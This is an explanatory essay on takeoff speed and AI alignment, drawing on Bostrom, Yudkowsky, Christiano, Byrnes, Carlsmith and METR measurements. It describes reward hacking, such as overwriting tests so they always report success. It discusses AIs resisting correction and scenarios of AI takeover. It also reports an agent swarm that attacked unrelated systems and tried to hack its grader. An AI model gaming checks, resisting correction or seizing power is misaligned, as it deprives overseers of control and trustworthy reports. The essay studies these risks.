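# How hard would it be to align AI in a fast takeoff?

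## What are takeoff and alignment, and how are language models trained?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, which is AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its makers intend. A takeoff lasting only months would leave people little time to discover that a system had the wrong aims and to correct them.

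Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument at length in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a recent and unusually stark version, *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) predicts a very fast takeoff ("foom" is slang for one), driven by a kind of AI that nobody has yet invented. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead think today's language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

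### What "fast" can mean

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they take. According to the research group AI Impacts, his ranges are decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Later writers have shortened the scale. For example, *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, counts a change over months or years as slow. From here on, "fast" means months or less and "slow" means years.

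The abruptness of a takeoff is different from its speed. AI could go from human level to superintelligence in three months along a smooth curve that forecasters had predicted, or take ten years and make one leap that surprised everyone. Smooth progress helps safety researchers because they can test a method on a slightly weaker system first. Google DeepMind's safety team relies on this. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general ability will not jump while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They don't assume any limit on how much progress could happen in a month, since AI systems that automate research might take many small steps very quickly.

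People also use "fast takeoff" to mean that one project leaves all the others behind. Speed makes this more likely, because if the whole takeoff lasts six months, a rival six months behind has missed it. The source of the progress also matters. *Three types of intelligence explosion* finds that power would be spread more widely if progress depended on better chips and more chip factories as well as better software, rather than on software alone. Byrnes expects a takeoff that is quick, abrupt and confined to one place, with somewhere between zero and two years separating a seemingly irrelevant technology from superintelligence. Someone could agree that takeoff would be quick without agreeing that it would be abrupt or confined to one place.

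The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff that doesn't require deciding when an AI counts as "human-level". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval. Doubling in one year requires growth of 100%.

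Christiano's test measures how much the world changes beforehand, which is only loosely related to how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. Suppose output grew by 20% a year for four years, and then AI went from human level to superintelligence in ten weeks. The test would class that takeoff as slow, even though the AI improved quickly. The online essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the word "slow" also misleads listeners, who take it to mean that powerful AI is further off, when the people using it may expect large effects sooner. The essay recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

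### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom also offered a way to think about what sets the pace:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, treats the formula as true by definition. The formula gives a forecast only once someone estimates both quantities.

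A small example with invented numbers shows how much faster AI could improve if it helped with its own development. Suppose the first human-level system has an ability of 1, each additional point of ability takes ten units of effort, and a human team supplies one unit a month. Ability then rises by 0.1 a month and reaches 10 after 90 months. If the AI also contributes effort equal to its own ability, it starts by contributing as much as the whole team. The monthly gain becomes (1 + ability) ÷ 10, which grows as the system improves, and ability reaches 10 after about 17 months.

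| Who supplies the effort | Cost of one more point | Time from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 10 units | 90 months |
| People and the AI | 10 units | about 17 months |
| People and the AI | 10 units at first, rising in proportion to ability | about 73 months |
| People only | 1 unit | 9 months |

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) shows that if the AI's effort grows with its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion. Benthall thinks recalcitrance would rise, because better predictions require data and hardware that a program cannot obtain just by rewriting itself. He also points out that Bostrom gave no units for these quantities, which makes the formula hard to test.

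People can expect a fast takeoff for very different reasons. Byrnes observes that researchers who expect language models to lead to one assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but expect AI systems' effort on AI research to rise even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody finds the right kind of algorithm. Improvement could then be quick even if the AI contributed nothing to its own development, as in the nine-month case in the table.

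More recent models often represent the feedback as dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is some measure of the AI's capability and k is a constant. Growth is exponential when r equals 1, slower when r is between 0 and 1, and reaches infinity in finite time when r is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, since some limit would intervene. He adds that to follow such a curve, the time needed for one round of improvement would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. This is a demanding requirement because training runs and experiments take time.

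### What alignment covers

Technical alignment is the problem of building an AI that tries to do what its makers intend. It does not cover who builds the AI or under what rules. Alignment is separate from competence, so an aligned system can still make mistakes and a misaligned one can be extremely competent.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind separate misalignment from three other sources of severe harm. In misuse, a person directs the system to do damage against the developer's wishes, such as by having it help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI itself has the harmful aim. It might, for example, give confident answers that survive human checking even though it has the information to tell that they are false. A mistake involves no harmful aim, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because nobody recorded that the line needed repair. Harm can also come from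 interactions among many people, companies and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Governance deals with who may build powerful AI, what tests they must run first, and what happens if they skip them. It would still be needed if the technical problem of alignment were solved. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level ability or better) would itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because it could serve people with terrible aims. They think alignment methods that avoid this are possible in principle, but that many current ones plausibly make misuse easier. The DeepMind paper raises the concern that competition could push companies to cut corners on safety methods that already exist. Solving the technical problem would therefore remove only part of the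 risk, but without a solution, even well-meaning developers working under good rules would not know how to align their systems.

### Two ways to get the wrong goal

Much of the technical problem concerns reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by making actions more likely when they lead to a higher score. Software called the reward function assigns the score. Training can go wrong in the scoring or in what the system learns from it.

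Outer misalignment occurs when the reward function rewards something its designer did not want. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a system that earns points when its code passes a set of tests. The designer wants working code, but the system can also earn full points by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. Getting a high score in such an unwanted way is called reward hacking, or specification gaming.

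Inner misalignment, also called goal misgeneralization, can occur even when the scoring is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with an agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order, which it did not know at the start of each round. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following the new bot as its score fell further below zero, even though it could observe the negative rewards.

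Nobody had rewarded the agent for following a partner as such. In training, following the partner meant visiting the spheres in the right order, so both goals earned the same score. The agent had kept its skills and still steered around obstacles as well as before. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it only got stuck, which they count as a failure of ability. By competently pursuing the wrong goal, the agent scored worse than the roughly zero it would have earned by standing still. The researchers' definition concerns only behaviour and does not require that the agent "wants" anything in the human sense.

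### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The first stage is pretraining. The network's weights start out random, and the training software runs it over a huge body of mostly human text. At each position, the software takes the probability p that the network assigned to the actual next token and computes a loss of −log p. The loss is about 0.7 if p is 0.5 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. The software then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this process many times. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Byrnes stresses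 that this is odd by human standards, because a person can predict what a speaker will say next without feeling any pull to say it, whereas a base model's predictions directly produce its behaviour.

A base model is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions, if similar pages in its training data continue that way. Developers therefore train it further with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss on a much smaller collection of requests, each paired with the kind of reply the developer wants. People write some of these replies and other models generate the rest. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitative learning, in which a system gains abilities by learning to produce what its examples contain.

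Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next, and here the model has no text to copy. It produces several answers to the same request, and people judge which is better. From many such judgements the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. RL then adjusts the language model to write answers that score well. In many versions the quantity it maximizes has two parts:

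reward model's score − β × drift from the earlier model

The drift of a single answer is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to write it than the earlier model was. Its average over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty subtracted from an answer's score is β times its drift. With β at 0.5, a bizarre answer with a score of 9 and a drift of 10 ends up with 4, while an ordinary answer with a score of 6 and a drift of 2 ends up with 5. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. With enough RL against the reward model, the language model finds strange outputs that score highly but are useless, such as one word repeated endlessly. Byrnes therefore sees RLHF as a slight adjustment that favours some of the behaviour supplied by pretraining over the rest.

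RL on verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The model gets a mathematics problem or a programming task and usually writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Software checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and training makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. The score no longer depends on human judgment, so the model can improve on problems its trainers could not solve. But if the check covers only the result, the model is rewarded for any method that passes, including tampering with the tests.

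### The contrast with AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017, was given only the rules and learned everything else by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. It began with random moves, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, and a search to look ahead. After each game, training adjusted the network towards the moves the search had favoured and towards the actual result. By contrast, when RL begins, a language model can already write much as people do.

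Byrnes thinks the AI to worry about will be more like AlphaZero than like a chatbot. He calls it brain-like AGI, a future system that learns by the brain's methods, mainly RL and planning, without imitative learning. AlphaZero took a great deal of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far past it, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to follow the same pattern. But board games suit this method well because they have exact rules, an unambiguous score and unlimited practice. Byrnes grants that current RL algorithms do well in games like chess and fail in many other settings, so his forecast depends on someone inventing much better ones.

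How hard it would be to align AI in a fast takeoff therefore depends on three questions. How fast would AI go from human level to superintelligence, and would the change be abrupt and confined to one project? How hard is it to give such a capable system the goals its makers intend? Today's models learned from human text first and then from rewards, so how much can we infer from their behavior about later systems whose training may rely much more on rewards?

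## What could make takeoff fast, and how fast is progress now?

A fast takeoff could come from AI systems taking over the work of AI research, or from somebody finding a much better kind of learning algorithm. Measurements of current language models are good evidence about automated research but poor evidence about an algorithm nobody has invented.

### AI that does AI research

The modern dispute over self-improving AI took shape in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one project could build a system good enough to redesign itself, with each redesign making the next one easier, until it was far ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied that past accelerations, such as farming and industry, came from a great many innovations that spread from place to place.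 He expected powerful AI to need a similar number of innovations, contributed by many firms that copied from and traded with one another, so no single system would get far ahead of the rest.

Neither of them had a number to argue over. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast the question as one about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its extra intelligence to make itself smarter. Forecasters now have a standard measure of this, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles once. Software efficiency means how much capability developers get from a fixed amount of computing power, or compute. Doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

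Take the simple case in which AI does all the research and adding more AI researchers wastes nothing. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so effort grows in step with efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it, but the work now goes twice as fast. Therefore:

length of the next doubling ÷ length of the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

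At r = 1.2, the research needed rises by a factor of about 1.78 while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.8, the research needed rises by a factor of about 2.38, so each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. The table shows ten doublings, which together make software about a thousand times as efficient, assuming the first takes six months.

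| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | about 12 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | about 3 years |
| 3.6 | 61% | about 15 months |

Discussions of r tend to concentrate on whether it is above 1, because that decides whether progress speeds up or slows down. But an r of 1.2 does not by itself give a takeoff of months. The thousandfold gain takes about three years if the first doubling takes six months, and about six months if the first doubling takes one, so the pace at the moment of automation matters a great deal. (This r is not the exponent in the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, although both have their dividing line at 1. Returns of 1.2 correspond to an exponent of about 1.17.)

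Published estimates fall both above and below 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI trends, estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Language models are harder to study because the companies don't publish how much research goes into them. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, used a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so the feedback dies out almost at once. They estimated about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

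The AI Futures Project, whose members published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has a more detailed model of the same loop. The model covers both AI's contribution to coding and its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives within months of AI taking over AI research. Byrnes estimates that the scenario's AI systems still do millions of person-years of research in that time.

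All these models have to account for the supply of chips. Researchers must test their ideas, and tests on large models use a lot of compute. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each would have a hundredth as much compute for experiments. Suppose labour and compute matter equally, so that quadrupling either one doubles the pace of research. A hundredfold increase in labour would then make research only ten times faster. In the simple case above, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. At r = 1.2, each doubling would instead take about 26% longer than the last.

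One reply is that better software also lets experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps only to the extent that results from small experiments carry over to large models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes seriously the possibility that many algorithmic improvements appear only at larger training scales. If so, progress could be much slower for a company with a fixed supply of chips.

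Historical data give conflicting evidence on whether a software-only explosion is feasible. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) fitted two models to the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first model, researchers and compute substitute well for each other, and a software-only explosion looks feasible. The second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. It implies that extra researchers are of little use without extra compute, which makes a software-only explosion look unlikely.

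### Would weaker versions come first?

Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. He reasoned that because many companies are trying to build profitable AI, one of them should have a system that could transform the world over several years before any has a slightly better one that could do it in a year. He and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2021. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at roughly its usual rate until an AI killed everyone.

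Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has forerunners. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain one. But he rejected the inference that almost the same technology has almost the same effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design, yet they do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also thought that regulation and habit would keep weaker AI from noticeably raising economic output. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference as long as trials and approvals took most of the time.

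Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution did not select for the ability to build rockets, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and will pay for partial success along the way. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a small change to a brain can unlock a very wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might stumble on a similar change.

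Language models have so far developed more as Christiano expected than as Yudkowsky did. Each strong model followed slightly weaker ones that were already worth paying for. This suggests progress will stay smooth as long as developers keep improving the same kind of system, but Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens when they find a different kind.

### A new paradigm

Byrnes's case in *Foom & Doom 1* begins with the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. The instructions for building a brain must fit in a small genome, and evolution changed rather little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people invented farming, science and computers without further changes to that design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly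 simple core that someone could discover. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does.

Based on his views about which calculations the brain performs, Byrnes guesses that a human-level system would need roughly one consumer gaming GPU to run at human speed, and even to be trained from scratch. That is about a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. He expects training to take a couple of weeks, because a computer could run through the experience of a childhood in parallel and at high speed.

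Without human text to imitate, a brain-like system would have to work out language and ideas largely for itself. Byrnes compares this to the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a new sign language when nobody had taught them one. Hardly anyone would notice such a system until it could do something that language models can't. But he thinks any obstacle that could stop it short of superintelligence would already have stopped it before it got that far. He estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most two years for a team of 15.

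Byrnes's calendar estimate of zero to two years follows from these numbers. At the low end, a single training run passes both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. The estimate doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes expects self-improvement too, but an AI good enough at research to speed up progress would have the same kind of competence in every other field, so the critical period would already be over.

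Some steps in Byrnes's argument are stronger than others. The brain shows that a compact learning algorithm can reach human-level intelligence, but not that a first working copy would need only a few person-years of further effort. People also learn over two decades, with bodies and teachers, and a simulated childhood may be harder to provide than Byrnes supposes. Much of the rest of the argument depends on his compute estimate, which he states in the post but argues for elsewhere.

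One objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he gives some examples, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also thinks that language models will remain an ordinary research aid in the search, like a programming library. If AI systems did discover the new algorithm, the two stories of fast takeoff would become one, but Byrnes isn't sure this would matter because his concern is what happens after the discovery.

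Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, responded to Byrnes that weaker versions of the new algorithm would come first, because early attempts at a new method usually work badly and people improve them over time. Researchers could also combine a half-working version with language models, using each for what it did best. The new method would then be useful, and attract attention and money, well before it could match people by itself. This is a reason to doubt Byrnes's claim that almost nothing visible would happen before the last two years.

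Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with board games. In Go, going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much compute, or five to eight doublings. So an improvement that takes programmers "very little extra work" can still require much more compute.

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a smooth takeoff to name a bottleneck that would be slow to remove. It must allow the new method to do impressive things on the way to human-level ability, yet keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. He adds that developers who got stuck could turn to some 100,000 existing papers on the details of how the brain works.

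Greenblatt's figures for Go suggest that compute could be the bottleneck. Whether it is depends almost entirely on how much compute the system needs to reach human level. If one gaming GPU is enough, a small company could afford 300, and the need for extra compute would delay nobody for long. If human level already takes one of the world's largest data centres, no one could quickly acquire 300 more. So only someone who doubts Byrnes's compute estimate can readily answer his challenge by pointing to compute.

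### How fast is progress now?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the most widely watched measure of how fast they are improving. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure had been about one hour.

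The doubling time has been shrinking. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put it at about 210 days over the longer history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to then. The latest figure is about 110 days. Greenblatt had thought that a large scale-up of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by that August. It didn't, and he noted that progress had come without any very large jump.

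Errors in estimating how long tasks take people affect the trend in AI time horizons less than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in horizon also don't always reflect equal improvements in AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some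 of the early growth in horizons exaggerates how much the models improved.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale and doesn't rely on human timings. Epoch AI's newsletter reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point jump equaled roughly four months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have focused reinforcement learning on both subjects because software can check the answers, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

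Companies have been buying chips and hiring people, so faster benchmark progress does not show that AI is causing the speedup. The best evidence on the cause is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

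Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the change. METR's staff found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although some researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

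Outsiders cannot check much of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with progress otherwise at its old rate. The results from unreleased models make a continuing acceleration more likely. The size of the estimate also surprised informed observers such as Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

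If AI doubles the overall rate of AI progress, it must increase researchers' productivity by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding software improvements, so the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her final estimate to a very uncertain 10 or so, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

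Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, making researchers ten times as fast only doubles the rate of progress, because other inputs limit the gain. AI's contribution must keep rising to sustain that rate unless compute grows faster, since each further improvement is harder to find.

Davidson draws a more limited conclusion from the METR report. Compute growth had not accelerated, so a strong version of the bottleneck view would have predicted little benefit from extra labour. That version now looks wrong, though a bottleneck could still plausibly appear later. He now thinks it much more likely that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more likely that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Even without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress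 two to three times as fast.

That would not be enough for a fast takeoff unless superintelligence lay close to human level. Suppose the gap between them equals ten years of progress at the old rate. At three times that rate, takeoff would last more than three years. To finish in six months, progress would have to be twenty times as fast as the old rate.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts more than Davidson did. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* calculates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, five months ahead of their original scenario, *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before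 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a 1.7-fold acceleration by November less than a 4% chance. They have not settled on why they underestimated the acceleration, so there is considerable uncertainty about the model behind their revised dates.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind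 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In that report, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements can be true. AI can do a growing share of the work while the pace stays level, if the work is also getting harder. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to changes since October. Either way, Google's steady rate is a reason not to assume that every company has doubled its pace.

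To automate research, AI would also need good judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests on tasks that are harder to verify. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A research team that can run any experiment but often picks the wrong ones will waste much of its extra speed.

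Work inside the companies is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that METR's trend would predict at an 80% success rate with those that models managed at the same rate in real work at OpenAI and Google. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would be a delay of about 18 months, but Naam found that the gap at OpenAI was widening between June and October, which would make the delay longer. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that models can speed up research considerably despite such weaknesses, but they would have to overcome them to automate research fully.

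All this evidence concerns automated research. Steady improvement in language models cannot rule out Byrnes's new paradigm, since in *Foom & Doom 1* he expects it to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence. But the measurements do test his premise that language models will never reach superintelligence first. He predicts that they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human intervention. A horizon of 27 hours, or three to four working days, is well short of that. If the current doubling time held, the horizon would reach a full working year in a little under two years.

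## Why would a faster takeoff make alignment harder?

A faster takeoff would make alignment harder even if it ended with the same AI system, built by the same methods and with the same faults. The faults would be just as dangerous in a two-month takeoff as in a two-year one, but people would have much less time to notice them, work out what caused them and fix them.

Suppose that finding and fixing a fault takes three months, and that an AI system becomes ten times more capable during the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts two years, developers can complete eight rounds of repair, and the system becomes about a third more capable during each. If it lasts two months, the system makes the whole tenfold gain before developers can finish the first repair.

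| Length of takeoff | Complete rounds of repair | Gain in ability during one round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 4 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 2 | 3.2-fold |
| 2 months | 0 | the full tenfold, a month before the round ends |

The number of rounds depends on how quickly developers can make repairs and how quickly AI improves. If AI systems could help cut a repair to one week, even the two-month takeoff would leave room for eight rounds. But if AI progress doubles in pace and repairs take as long as before, developers get half as many rounds for the same gain in ability. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, so this may already be happening there, unless its safety work has sped up too.

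One round of testing and fixing is rarely enough, because a fix can hide a fault without removing it. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that problems suppressed by a first patch may return when a system becomes more intelligent. Developers need a second round to discover that a fix has failed and a third to try a different one.

### The first critical try

The 2022 warning was part of a long list of reasons why Yudkowsky expected AI to kill everyone. A central claim was that alignment must work on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure at that level. Yudkowsky thought people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expected that within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world, five others would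 be able to as well, so there would also be a deadline.

This argument doesn't require a fast takeoff, because smooth progress helps only if people can respond faster than the danger grows. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, complains that people keep hearing the argument as a claim that superintelligence would win instantly. He gives the example of Germany's invasion of France in 1940. The German army crossed the border one battalion at a time, but France still couldn't study the first battalion and rebuild its fortifications before the next arrived.

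He also describes how NASA lost two spacecraft. Engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so they could correct faults after launch. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no more updates. A plan to correct an AI after release could fail in the same way if the AI's faults included resisting correction. NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that leaked and built up over eleven months in space, and tests on Earth could not have fully reproduced those conditions.

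Having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned, but it almost never is. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. So the chance of failure depends a lot on how similar weak AI systems are to dangerous ones.

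Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, also asks whether there has to be a critical try. He ties the critical try to the moment when AI systems first have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. From then on, people are no longer protected by AI's inability to take over and are safe only if it chooses not to. He distinguishes four situations.

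| What would be enough for a takeover | How people might avoid this situation |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several AIs acting together | Prevent them from coordinating, and depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Many AIs seeking power separately within a short period | Very hard, since preventing coordination isn't enough |
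| Many AIs seeking power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. But defending a computer network against a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, and the two might then be able to take over together. He thinks this will be hard to avoid if AI development doesn't slow down.

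A faster takeoff makes each of these situations harder to avoid. A single system is more likely to get far ahead of everything that could restrain it, and separate failures happen closer together. If two AIs escape human control six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes. In a two-month takeoff, they would have to deal with both at once.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that it will be hard to prevent one AI from gaining a decisive advantage. He uses "free energy" to mean opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken, such as poorly secured chips or profitable businesses that nobody has started. Paul Christiano had suggested that aligned AI systems could use up these opportunities before a misaligned one arrived. Byrnes replies that a far more capable system would find many that its predecessors had missed. Dividing the takeoff into three or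 five stages wouldn't help, because at least one stage would still be large enough for the new system to overpower all the earlier ones. This objection wouldn't apply to a takeoff with very many small steps, but Byrnes finds such a gradual takeoff implausible.

### Which faults show up in weak systems?

Some serious faults do appear while AI is too weak to do lasting harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

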